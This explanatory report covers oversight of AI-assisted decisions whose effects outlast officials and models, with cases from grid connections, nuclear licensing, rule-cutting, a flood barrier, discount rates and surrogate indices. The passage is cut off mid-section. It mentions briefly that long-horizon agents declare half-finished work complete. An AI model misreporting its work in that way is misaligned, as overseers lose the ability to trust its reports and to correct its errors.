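# Overseeing AI decisions whose consequences outlast the careers of the overseers

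## Which AI decisions outlast their overseers

Long-horizon oversight of AI means approving, monitoring and correcting decisions that an AI system has helped to make and whose main effects will arrive after the people responsible have left their posts. For generations, officials have approved dams, pension schemes and reactors without staying to see how they turned out. AI adds a further difficulty because the company that runs the model behind a proposal will usually withdraw that model within a few years, so neither the person who approved the proposal nor the model used to prepare it will be available when the results are known. This has become a practical problem because AI systems now do some of the work behind grid connections, reactor licences, investment portfolios and government rules.

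An overseer is a person or body with the authority and duty to approve, monitor, correct or stop what an AI system proposes or does. A minister, a utility regulator, a pension board and an engineer who must sign a design before its release can all be overseers. Someone who only receives a copy of the proposal is not an overseer, even if they are an expert.

### Reviewing a decision and being able to stop it

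The verbs in that definition cover two different powers. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how writers on management and on AI use "oversight" and "control", finds that many treat them as the same thing, and distinguishes the two. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures. The paper describes it, in a phrase from the management literature, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight operates at the level of policy or examines what has already happened, and it works by detecting faults, repairing damage and giving people reasons to do better next time. Appeals against automated judgments, liability for harm and accident reports are all oversight in this sense. So is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weak points. But red-teaming prevents failures only if somebody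 can then hold back the release, and Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight in general requires control.

The distinction matters more than usual for a decision with distant effects. Appeals, lawsuits and audits all start after somebody notices an error. If the error surfaces in year 30, the official who approved the plan cannot learn from it, and a successor may have to pay for damage that it is too late to stop. An overseer's useful powers are therefore refusing a proposal, sending it back, or insisting on a smaller first step before the commitment is made. Manheim and Homewood also point to a basic result of control theory, that controlling a system requires knowing it and getting enough feedback from it. A hundred-year project provides very little feedback in its first four years.

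A person can sign off on an AI decision without having any real power to stop it. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person's job is to approve a result the computer has already fixed, and they regard this as a veneer of oversight on an automated process. An overseer who has a week to read a proposal, no budget for a second opinion and no alternative to consider is in nearly the same position, whatever authority the statute gives them.

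### Three lengths of time

Whether a decision outlasts its overseers depends on three durations. The consequence horizon is the time from a decision until most of its important effects have occurred. The overseer's tenure is how long that person, or a board's current members, stay in post. The AI model's service life is the time from its release until its operator withdraws it.

When the consequence horizon exceeds the overseers' tenure, overseer turnover means that new people replace those who judged the decision before anyone knows its results. The original overseers never find out whether they judged well, and their successors have to defend or repair a choice they did not make. A model's short service life causes a different problem, because nobody can ask follow-up questions of a model that is no longer running, and its replacement may weigh the same evidence differently. This can happen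 well within a single term of office, leaving an overseer who approved a plan based on one model's analysis to manage it with another's.

A nuclear example shows how short an AI model's service life can be. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI tool at Idaho National Laboratory drafted a chapter of a reactor safety document. The tool ran on gpt-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The report is dated 27 February 2026, and the government cloud service used for the work had scheduled the model's retirement for 31 March. An engineer who questioned a number in the draft in April could not have asked the system that wrote it. Even in February, a second run would have produced different text, because the output is not reproducible, as Sinha Roy and colleagues note.

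### Long tasks are a different problem

In the AI literature, "long-horizon" usually describes tasks that take many steps, rather than decisions with long-lasting consequences. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to finish it. The survey collects failures that occur some hours into a job, when an agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares half-finished work complete, or drifts away from the goal. A related measure, the time horizon, is the length of task an agent can complete at a fixed reliability, measured in the hours a person would need.

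Neither quantity measures how long the results last. An agent may spend twelve hours and thousands of actions reorganising a company's software, and an engineer can restore the old version within hours. A planning model may produce one sentence, "build the larger barrier", in a single step, and a city lives with the result for a century. The agent is hard to oversee because nobody watches every step, while the barrier is hard to oversee because the people who watched the decision closely may have left their jobs long before its consequences end.

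Both problems call for measures of progress before the final outcome. Chen and colleagues found across their whole corpus that a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers respond by building such intermediate measures. The developers of an agent can run the task again next week to check whether their measures predicted success, but an overseer can't rerun a century to do the same.

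### Four questions for sorting decisions

Most AI-assisted decisions do not need special treatment, and an overseer who gave it to all of them would have no time for the few that do. The overseer can identify those few by asking four questions.

1. How long do the effects last? The comparison is between the consequence horizon and the overseer's remaining time in post. An official with six months left faces turnover on decisions that a newcomer would see through.
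2. Can a later overseer undo them? An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo later, or only at a cost far above the cost of choosing differently now.
3. How soon would an error show? What counts is when somebody could notice it with the instruments and reporting that will actually exist, and whether that moment comes before undoing the decision gets expensive.
4. How much did the AI system shape the choice? It decides if its output takes effect without anyone's approval. It recommends if it selects or ranks options and a person adopts one. It prepares documents if it drafts, extracts or flags material on which somebody else forms a judgement.

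If a decision's effects end while the present overseer is still in post, ordinary supervision is enough and the decision needs no further sorting. If the effects last longer but errors show early and the decision is easy to reverse, whoever holds the post at the time can correct it, provided somebody keeps checking. The hard cases are decisions with lasting effects that are difficult to reverse and whose errors show late. For these, the present overseer may be the last person who can practically change course.

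The AI system's share in the decision comes last because it shows the overseer what to check. A small share does not override the other answers. A model that only drafts can still put a wrong figure into a document that governs a plant for forty years, so the overseer should check the figures. If the system recommends an option, the overseer should examine the options it left out as closely as the one it picked. If the system decides automatically, the overseer should test the off switch first.

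The detection question is the weakest part of the procedure because people must imagine how an error they have not thought of would be discovered. The answers also depend on whether people are sorting a single case or the method used to process many. A single grid application or share sale may look minor while the method that processes hundreds of them does not, so the method is worth sorting as well as the case.

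| Case | Effects last | Undoing them | An error shows | The AI system's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection reviews | Decades, once a plant exists | Cheap before construction, costly after | In weeks for a wrong rejection, perhaps years for a wrong acceptance | Prepares documents |
| Reactor safety papers | Decades | Cheap in draft, costly after construction | At expert review, or much later in operation | Prepares documents |
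| Screening by a sovereign fund | Months or years per trade, longer for the method | Cheap, at the market price | Months to years | Prepares documents, close to recommending |
| Pruning of government rules | Years to decades | Slow, through new rulemaking | When the harm that the rule prevented returns | Recommends |
| Stratospheric aerosol injection | Decades or longer | Only by a slow wind-down | After years, because weather hides it | Recommends, in simulations only |

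### Grid connections and reactor papers

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In April 2026, developers applied to connect 811 proposed generation projects with a combined capacity of 220 gigawatts. PJM (2026) announced that HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, was picking out sections of the application documents for further review and helping to assess them. By August, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), 715 projects had advanced to a study process that takes one to two years. Natural gas made up almost half of their capacity. PJM was still evaluating what difference the tool made.

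HyperQ prepares documents, and people make the decisions. A dispute over one rejected project shows how that human review works. On 3 August, PJM turned down a developer's application to connect a 100-megawatt battery because the computer model of the plant's electrical behaviour still had faults. The developer complained to the federal energy regulator, arguing among other things that PJM's online portal had not flagged the faults as outstanding. PJM (2026) answered that the portal checks only whether an applicant has responded in each field, and that a PJM engineer then examines the contents by hand. The portal is not HyperQ, but any automated check can lead an applicant to mistake the absence of a warning for approval, as this developer did.

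By the sorting questions, this case is less serious than its scale suggests. A wrong rejection shows quickly because the applicant has every reason to object (this one did so in 22 days), and the applicant can apply again in a later cycle. A wrong acceptance may still be caught, since PJM repeats its review of deficiencies in later phases. The risk becomes serious once the plant is built. If the stability study was wrong, a disturbance could knock other generators off the grid, and fixing the problem would then require new equipment rather than a corrected file.

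Utility Dive reported that David Rosner, a member of the federal energy commission, compared two studies of one large group of projects. The Midcontinent grid operator took two years to do the study manually, and software from the company Pearl Street reproduced it in ten days with largely similar results. This was automation software, and Rosner did not call it AI. The match is reassuring about the software, but any mistake in the manual study would have been reproduced too. Seeing how the grid behaves with those plants connected is a separate test that takes years.

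Nuclear licensing has longer effects and less tolerance for error. Idaho National Laboratory's draft chapter described a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test building. The tool gave the building's maximum leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the source document set it at 5,500. Sinha Roy and colleagues found no support for the 10,500 figure in any source. The reviewers also found an emergency cooling system that belongs to other kinds of reactor, and a power rating of 600 megawatts in a facility that can host at most 20. They still judged the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would halve the work of writing one. Two newer models got the leak limit right when given the same prompt for that section.

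Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but as drafts improve, the errors that remain will tend to be plausible and harder to notice. An expert would spot a wildly wrong power rating at once but could miss a leak limit that is off by a factor of two, especially after reading forty clean pages.

In a second, faster demonstration, the Department of Energy (2026) reported that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had turned a preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of licence-style text in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the output. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) described the exercise as a proof of concept and reported, citing a department spokesperson, that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. Confusing the two is serious because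 a reactor operator may leave the normal range for a time but must not cross the safety limit.

In both demonstrations, AI prepared the documents and experts judged them. According to slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its AI companion for technical reviewers must likewise always remain an assistance tool with a human in the loop. But applicants and the regulator are both starting to use AI. The Department of Energy's team plans a reviewing agent that will check AI-generated applications against the NRC's guidance before anyone submits them. If the applicant's drafting tool and the NRC's companion share a blind spot, their agreement gives the human reviewer no independent confirmation on that point. It is therefore sensible to ask how much AI shaped both the proposal and the review.

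Guerra and Khlaaf question whether the time saved is worth having. Their critical report for the AI Now Institute examines how generative AI and other ways of fast-tracking nuclear projects affect safety, security and the safeguards against weapons proliferation. Faster drafting doesn't shorten the plant's life, so people spend less time with the material behind a decision whose consequences still last decades. Experts who write a safety analysis by hand learn about the plant as they work, and some later become its reviewers. The demonstrations measured the hours saved but not this learning.

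### A sovereign fund and a rule-cutting tool

In finance, AI systems tend to inform decisions that are easy to reverse. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue for present and future generations. In early 2026 it described using a language model to screen companies entering its portfolio for signs of forced labour, corruption and similar risks. The model flags a company, and the fund's staff decide whether to sell. If they change their minds, they can buy the shares back the next morning, though the price may have changed.

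The fund's long-term decisions are made outside the screening process. In 2017, for example, the Norwegian parliament, advised by human experts, backed an increase in the share of equities to 70 per cent, which affects returns for as long as the fund exists. The screening method could still have long-term effects. A model that regularly overlooks one kind of abuse, say because the local press does not report it in English, would skew thousands of small decisions the same way over many years without any single trade looking wrong.

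Government rules are harder to reverse. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, had built an AI tool to identify which of about 200,000 federal regulations the law no longer required. The unit aimed to eliminate half of the 200,000. At the housing department, the tool had contributed to decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and an employee there told the newspaper that it had misread the law in several places.

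Here the AI system recommends rules to cut, and staff review its list. A US agency also normally has to publish a proposed repeal and take comments on it. Restoring a repealed rule requires the same process, often over years, while landlords, lenders and builders adjust to its absence. There is also little evidence when a rule has worked. If a safety requirement prevented a fire every fifteen years, its removal will look like a pure saving for quite some time. By November 2025, about four months after the newspaper described the tool, the head of the federal personnel office was saying that DOGE, which oversaw it, no longer existed as a central body.

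### When stopping is the dangerous act

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles, usually sulphates, at an altitude of around 20 kilometres. No government runs such a programme, and AI has a role in this field only in research. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) proposed training a system in a simulated climate to choose how much to inject and where. Nobody would act on its recommendations in the real world.

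Stopping can be dangerous once aircraft have spent decades cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere, although most discussion of oversight assumes that stopping is safe when in doubt. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them, while the greenhouse gases whose warming they mask stay for centuries. If the flights ended suddenly, much of the masked warming would occur quickly, an effect known as termination shock. Jones and colleagues (2013) compared eleven climate models in which a dimmed sun offset rising carbon dioxide for fifty years and then returned to full strength at once. Global temperature rose rapidly afterward.

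Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that the danger is easier to manage than it sounds. Because the particles take months to fall out of the atmosphere, there would be time to resume, and a handful of countries with spare aircraft could restart a programme that one of them had abandoned. A gradual phase-out would avoid the shock altogether. Their argument holds up reasonably well as engineering, but it requires a great deal from institutions. A forty-year wind-down would span ten four-year terms, and each government would have to keep paying for flights it had never chosen to start.

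So for this kind of decision, the power to halt is worth little on its own and may be harmful. An overseer needs the power to slow down safely, which requires spare equipment, money set aside and a schedule that the next team will honour. This would matter even more if an AI controlled the dose, because switching it off in alarm with nothing ready to take over could also end the injections.

### The river barrier

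In an invented case, a city on a tidal river needs flood protection for the next 100 years. An AI planner recommends building a full barrier now for £700 million instead of a smaller one for £500 million. If the sea rises slowly, the smaller barrier is enough for the whole century. The planner estimates a 30 per cent chance that the sea rises fast, in which case the smaller barrier would need a £600 million upgrade in year 20. Both options protect the city equally well if the upgrade arrives on time. The overseers are a board that can approve or refuse the plan. The board changes every four years, and the operator retires each AI model after two years.

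The consequences therefore last for 25 terms of office and 50 model lifetimes. The sixth board will make the upgrade decision, using advice from the eleventh model, sixteen years after the first board has left office.

The barrier belongs in the hard class on the sorting questions. Its effects last a century. A full barrier is irreversible because demolishing it would not recover the £700 million, whereas a later board can pay to enlarge the smaller one. A proper appraisal would also include the value of being able to wait. An error in the 30 per cent figure will not show clearly for many years. The AI planner's role is to recommend.

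If a pound in year 20 counts for as much as a pound today, the expected cost of the smaller barrier is

500 + 0.30 × 600 = £680 million,

which is £20 million less than the full barrier. The average conceals a wide spread. With a slow rise the smaller barrier saves the city £200 million; with a fast one it costs £400 million extra. The two options cost the same when the probability of a fast rise is 200/600, or one in three. The planner's estimate lies just over three percentage points below that line, well within the range in which a different climate model or an extra decade of tide records might move it.

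The planner has recommended the option with the higher expected cost. This may be justified, because a board in year 20 might fail to find the £600 million, or find it five years late, and a flood in the meantime could cost more than either barrier. Or the recommendation may rest on an assumption that nobody has examined. The first board should ask which is the case and get the answer in writing, because the model will no longer be available in year three. The board also has its own interest in the decision, since the smaller barrier saves it £200 million now and leaves any bill for the upgrade to people who may still be at school. How large that bill looks today depends on how much a cost is discounted for being twenty years away.

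## Choosing how much weight distant effects get

The upgrade that the river board may leave to its successors costs £600 million in year 20. To compare it with money spent this year, an appraiser works out its present value, the sum today that counts as equal to a given cost or benefit later. The calculation needs a discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit counts for less than the same one today. For a rate r and a delay of t years,

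present value = amount ÷ (1 + r)^t.

At 3 per cent, the £600 million upgrade in year 20 has a present value of £332 million. The smaller barrier's expected cost is then 500 + 0.30 × 332, or about £600 million, compared with £680 million without discounting. Its advantage over the full barrier grows from £20 million to £100 million, and the probability of a fast rise in sea level at which the two cost the same goes up from 33 to 60 per cent. At 7 per cent, the upgrade's present value falls to £155 million. That is less than the £200 million the board saves by building the smaller barrier, so the full barrier would cost more even if a fast rise were certain.

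An AI planner that adds up costs across decades applies a discount rate, even if that rate is zero and nobody chose it. AI models have shown time preferences of their own in tests, so the board should set the rate itself.

It should also check whether the rate includes inflation. The UK government's 3 per cent discount rate is a real rate, which excludes inflation. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a roundtable from November 2026, one speaker contrasts it with a five-year government bond yield of around 5 per cent, which includes inflation. A closer comparison is the yield on long-dated, inflation-protected UK bonds, which was about 2 per cent in summer 2026.

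### Building the rate from its parts

Spackman (2016) traces two rival approaches through the economic literature. Under social opportunity cost, public money should earn at least what it would have earned in private hands, so the discount rate comes from market returns. Under social time preference, the rate depends on how much people today care about the welfare of later people, and on how much less an extra pound is worth to richer people. According to HM Treasury, the UK moved from opportunity cost to time preference in the 2003 Green Book, the manual British officials use to appraise public spending.

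The formula behind the time-preference approach is the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, use it as their starting point. The derivation begins with a sum. As Freeman and Groom set it out in another paper, the government adds up an average person's wellbeing in every year, giving each later year a little less weight. Call the yearly reduction in weight δ, and let U′(c) stand for the wellbeing that one extra pound brings to someone who consumes c pounds a year. In today's pounds, a pound in year t is then worth

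e^(−δt) × U′(cₜ) ÷ U′(c₀).

Economists usually assume that U′(c) = c^(−μ), so that a 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra pound by about μ per cent. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, the ratio of the two U′ terms becomes e^(−μgt), and the whole expression becomes e^(−(δ + μg)t). A future pound therefore loses value at the rate δ + μg a year. The UK adds an allowance for risk, L, which gives

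r = δ + μg + L.

The term δ is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that counts later welfare for less only because it is later. The product μg instead reflects a forecast that later people will be richer and a judgement about how much less an extra pound will then matter to them. With μ at 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them. The UK's old values were 0.5 per cent for δ, 1 for μ, 2 per cent for g and 1 per cent for L, which give a discount rate of 3.5 per cent.

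More than half of that rate came from expected growth. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year instead, μg would be minus 1 per cent, and the same formula would give a much lower rate. This matters for any project meant to protect people if the future goes badly, because the standard rate assumes that consumption will grow.

### What the 2026 review changed

Under the old UK schedule, appraisers applied 3.5 per cent to years 1 to 30, 3.0 per cent to years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. Freeman and Groom recommended 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25 per cent for nearly the same bands. Their half-point cut to the initial rate combines several larger changes that partly cancel out.

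They lowered g from 2 to 1.5 per cent. The old figure was the average growth in British consumption per head between 1949 and 1999, and both official forecasts and the record of the past 50 years now point lower. They raised μ from 1 to 1.25, since recent evidence for the UK puts it somewhere between 1 and 1.5. At 1.25, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. They left δ at 0.5 per cent. Then they subtracted half a point for rare disasters, because the possibility of a very deep slump makes it more valuable to put something aside for the future. The sum is

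0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 per cent.

Freeman and Groom treat this only as an estimate. After comparing it with inflation-protected bond yields, a stakeholder survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2 per cent for risk-free benefits.

The remaining 1 per cent is L. It used to cover existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. In the new scheme it is the same size but covers the tendency of a typical project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. A railway, for example, is busiest in good years, when people need an extra pound least, so its benefits deserve somewhat less weight. The 1 per cent premium, which makes up a third of the headline rate, is a compromise between estimates of about 0.5 per cent from models of welfare, near 1 per cent from surveys and about 1.9 per cent from market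 returns.

Freeman and Groom recommend a risk premium of minus 0.5 per cent for projects that do most of their good when society is doing badly, with pandemic preparedness as the main example. This makes the schedule 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75 per cent. A benefit of £1,000 million in year 100 would then be worth £339 million today, against £78 million on the standard schedule. A city would have a weak case for applying this premium to its flood barrier unless a flood there would drag down the national economy, since high tides don't otherwise coincide with recessions. The review would in any case require the Treasury's consent.

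Each of these percentages is a forward rate, which applies only to its own stretch of years. To value £1,000 million of flood damage avoided in year 100, an appraiser using the recommended schedule divides by 1.03 thirty times, by 1.025 forty-five times and by 1.0225 twenty-five times. The result is £78 million, compared with £51 million on the old schedule. Wrongly applying 2.25 per cent to all hundred years would give £108 million.

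Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom would replace a standard schedule of discount rates with explicit welfare analysis, in which analysts examine directly how a project would change people's wellbeing over time. Nobody can measure the right discount rate exactly, and the error compounds. If the correct rate is 2 per cent, using 2.5 per cent understates a benefit in year 20 by about a tenth. The correct value is 1.8 times the estimate by year 125 and 3.4 times by year 250. Freeman and Groom also recommend welfare analysis for the largest and most complex schemes at any horizon, including those that might change the growth rate on which the discount rate depends. The IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, has likewise asked whether tools designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to bring about fundamental change.

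Allowing a bespoke analysis instead of a fixed table is sensible, but it gives up some protection because the table is hard to manipulate. An AI system can produce a polished analysis of the year 2200 in an afternoon, but that analysis contains hundreds of assumptions, and an overseer needs more time to examine it than to check a calculation from the table.

### What the UK adopted, and the US rule

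The Treasury announced the cut from 3.5 to 3 per cent on 4 September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and promised details in the budget on 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new headline rate in the budget statement, along with other amendments. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and committed the government to reviewing the rate every five years.

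For a barrier meant to last a century, the headline rate matters less than the rates after year 30. Cutting the rate to 3 per cent for the first 30 years, and keeping the old rates after that, would raise the value of the £1,000 million from £51 million to £59 million. The rest of the increase to £78 million comes from the lower rates after year 30. Because ministers did not accept the whole review, an appraiser should take the later rates from the Treasury's current guidance, not from Freeman and Groom's table.

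US agencies appraise regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. The 2003 version tells them to show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate approximates how people trade present for future consumption, and the higher one is the average pre-tax return on private capital, so the circular uses both approaches Spackman describes. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the pair with a default of 2 per cent. An executive order of 31 January 2025 then directed the budget office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

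The £1,000 million in year 100 is worth £138 million at 2 per cent, £52 million at 3 per cent and £1.2 million at 7 per cent. An American agency that follows the 2003 circular may therefore present two figures for the same distant benefit, one 45 times the other, and leave the reader to decide between them.

| Discount rate | £1,000m of damage avoided in year 100 | Expected cost of the smaller barrier | Chance of a fast rise at which both barriers cost the same |
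|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000m | £680m | 33% |
| Old UK schedule | £51m | £590m | 66% |
| Recommended UK schedule | £78m | £600m | 60% |
| Flat 3% | £52m | £600m | 60% |
| Flat 7% | £1.2m | £547m | None; the full barrier always costs more |

### Why the rate falls with distance

The best-known argument for declining rates comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Suppose the correct rate is either 1 per cent or 7 per cent for all time, with equal probability. Weitzman argued that an appraiser should average the present values calculated at the two rates, rather than average the rates themselves and use 4 per cent.

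An effect valued at £1,000 million in year 10 has a present value of £905 million at a discount rate of 1 per cent and £508 million at 7 per cent. The average is £707 million, which corresponds to a single rate of about 3.5 per cent. If the effect occurs in year 100 instead, the two values are £370 million and £1.2 million, and their average of £185 million corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 per cent. Discounting at 4 per cent, the average of the two rates, would give only £20 million. The effective rate falls over time because almost all of the average value in year 100 comes from the 1 per cent case.

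The argument depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If chance picked 1 or 7 per cent afresh every year, good and bad years would even out, and the effective rate would stay at about 3.9 per cent at every distance. Christian Gollier, another economist, raised a deeper difficulty in 2004. A pound invested for 100 years grows to £2.70 at 1 per cent and £868 at 7 per cent. The average is £435, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 per cent, and this rate rises with distance. The same uncertainty therefore seemed to support opposite conclusions, depending on whether money was carried forward or backward in time. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Once the calculation includes how much an extra pound is worth to people in each possible future, both methods give the same answer, and the rate declines with distance if changes in returns are long-lasting.

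The size of the decline therefore depends on the evidence. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found its ordinary ups and downs too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. Uncertainty about whether the economy will settle into a different pattern of growth does justify one. Many of their survey respondents expect growth per head to drop from 1.5 to 1 per cent over the next century, and the historical data contain long spells of even slower growth. On this basis they let the rate fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, compared with a full point in the old schedule.

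### Whether later welfare counts for less

Philosophers have argued more about δ than about any other term in the formula. Ramsey, after whom the rule is named, thought a society should set it at zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

Derek Parfit developed the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing time with space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it, and Parfit saw no better reason to discount it for each year. He then considered the usual justifications for discounting one at a time. If distant effects are less certain or later people will be richer, an appraiser can allow for each of these separately. The Ramsey rule has its own terms for these allowances, L and μg, which leaves nothing for δ to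 represent.

The dispute became important in practice with the *Stern Review* of climate policy, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, solely to allow for the chance of human extinction, which at that rate is about 10 per cent over a century. With μ at 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, the discount rate came to 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, an American climate economist, replied in 2007 with a δ of 1.5 per cent and a μ of 2, which at 2 per cent growth give 5.5 per cent. The £1,000 million in year 100 is worth £249 million at Stern's rate and less than £5 million at Nordhaus's. But only about a third of the gap between the rates comes from δ. The rest comes from μ and growth, which Ramsey's and Parfit's arguments do not directly concern.

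Nordhaus argued that an appraiser should choose parameters that match how people actually save and invest, and should not substitute a philosopher's preferences for theirs. He did not claim that people in 2100 matter less. There is also a practical reason to match actual returns. If other investments earn 5.5 per cent, a city could invest £4.7 million today and have £1,000 million in year 100 to pay for the flood. Spending £249 million to prevent the same damage would leave its descendants poorer than they could have been.

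For overseers, the most relevant reply is that somebody has to make that investment and leave it alone. The fund would need to survive 25 boards, each with its own urgent uses for the money. If the first board turns down the barrier and creates no fund, the people of year 100 get the flood and no compensation. Money also cannot replace everything, and Freeman and Groom recommend using separate methods to value losses that have no substitute.

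Behaviour is also poor evidence for δ because interest rates show how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, not what they think they owe to others, and people not yet born can't trade or vote. Even in their own lives, people don't always want the good things first. According to the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health when they are older.

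Another objection is that a δ near zero demands too much of the present generation. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, applied Stern's parameters to a simple economy in which capital always earns 4 per cent. The best share of output to save is then (r − δ) ÷ (μr), where r is the return on capital, and Stern's values give 97.5 per cent. No generation would agree to live on the remaining 2.5 per cent. But raising μ to 2 halves the saving rate to 49 per cent with δ unchanged, so the absurd result counts against Stern's choice of μ at least as much as his choice of δ. Parfit's answer was that if there is a limit to the sacrifice one generation owes, people should state it openly and not build it into a discount rate that also reduces the weight given to harms they have no right to inflict.

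Parfit's argument is convincing on one narrow point, that a date alone is no reason to care less about somebody's welfare. Nordhaus's argument about what else the money could do is strong, as long as the alternative investment is real. Freeman and Groom acknowledge the view that δ should be zero and note that good measurements of public preferences are scarce, but they keep it at 0.5 per cent based on the available evidence and expert opinion. Taking that half-point off every step of their schedule would raise the present value of £1,000 million in year 100 from £78 million to £127 million.

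### When board members disagree about the rate

More discussion may not solve the problem facing a board whose members hold different views on discounting. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, two economists, proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that if members discount at different rates, every way of combining their preferences into a common plan sometimes picks one option when all of them prefer the other, lets one member dictate, or is time-inconsistent. A time-inconsistent group will later want to overturn its own plan even though it has learned nothing new.

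For example, suppose two members discount at 1 per cent and 7 per cent and add up their valuations with equal weight. They must choose between £100 million of benefits in year 50 and £125 million in year 60. Today, the patient member's valuation dominates because the impatient member barely cares about either date. Together they will wait the extra ten years for anything above £113 million, so they choose the £125 million. When year 50 arrives, the £100 million is available at once and the impatient member cares about it a great deal. The pair would now want £141 million to wait, so they take the £100 million, even though neither member's discount rate has changed.

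In an earlier laboratory study from 2014, Jackson and Yariv had people choose on behalf of groups whose members had different time preferences. About three-quarters of the choosers leaned toward the present in this way, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

A pair could keep to its original plan if, in year 50, it gave the impatient member only about a twentieth of the say. Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal (2018) defend this kind of consistency, in which the group keeps judging from the date of its first decision. That demands a lot of a board whose members have all changed since then. A more practical solution is to take the rate from outside, which amounts to accepting a dictator on this one question. Freeman and Groom want the Green Book to state a single rate for any given risk and maturity, and a board that adopted that rate would no longer have to combine its members'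 rates.

Even an official schedule can produce reversals if each new board restarts it from the first year. Suppose a project would cost £100 million in year 40 and return £170 million in year 60. Seen from today, both dates fall in the 2.5 per cent band of the recommended schedule, so the project passes if it returns more than £164 million. A board that appraises it afresh in year 40 will apply 3 per cent to the same twenty years and require £181 million, so the project will fail only because the schedule was restarted. A reversal would be reasonable if the later board had learned that growth was faster than its predecessors feared, since the schedule declines because growth is uncertain.

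### What goes in the file

An overseer should record the discount rate for each band of years, whether the rate includes inflation and risk, and the date from which the years are counted. The record should also give the source of the rate, including the edition of the official guidance. If the AI planner chose the rate, the record should state who accepted that choice and why.

An appraisal should list the undiscounted effects in each year beside the present values. Freeman and Groom recommend this for projects that span generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately from the calculation. A later board could also use the undiscounted figures to redo the calculation. If it had only a present value of £78 million, it could not tell whether its predecessors expected £1,000 million of damage in year 100 at the recommended rates or about £1,530 million at the old ones.

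Freeman and Groom would also stop officials from repeating the calculation at several rates, since a present value is supposed to express the Treasury's single best view. This would discourage officials from searching for a rate that justifies a project they favour. The board can follow the rule when it decides and still use other rates to question the AI planner. With a 30 per cent chance of a fast rise, the smaller barrier has the lower expected cost at every discount rate from zero to 7 per cent. How the planner discounted these costs therefore cannot explain its preference for the full barrier, and the board can ask about the planner's other assumptions.

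## Judging a proposal by early signs of its distant results

Before overseers can use a discount rate to convert a distant benefit into today's money, somebody has to estimate the benefit. Overseers who can't wait thirty years to measure it often judge by a surrogate, which is an early, measurable result used in place of a distant one. Cancer researchers measure tumours before they can count deaths, and education ministries look at test scores years before they know what the pupils will earn.

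One early measure seldom captures everything a decision changes, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a single prediction of the distant outcome. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) lists some uses of such methods, including estimates of how free tuition affects college completion and how changes to Twitter affect its users' engagement.

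### How the index works

The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from a trial in which some people or places received a new treatment and others did not. It includes the early measures but not the distant outcome, which has not happened yet. The second is older, covers other people or places, and includes both the same early measures and the distant outcome. It does not need to record who received any treatment.

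An analyst first estimates from the trial how much the treatment changed each early measure. The older data then supply a weight for each measure, which is how much the distant outcome tends to differ when that measure differs by one unit and the others stay the same. In the simplest version,

predicted long-term effect = (weight 1 × effect on measure 1) + (weight 2 × effect on measure 2) + …

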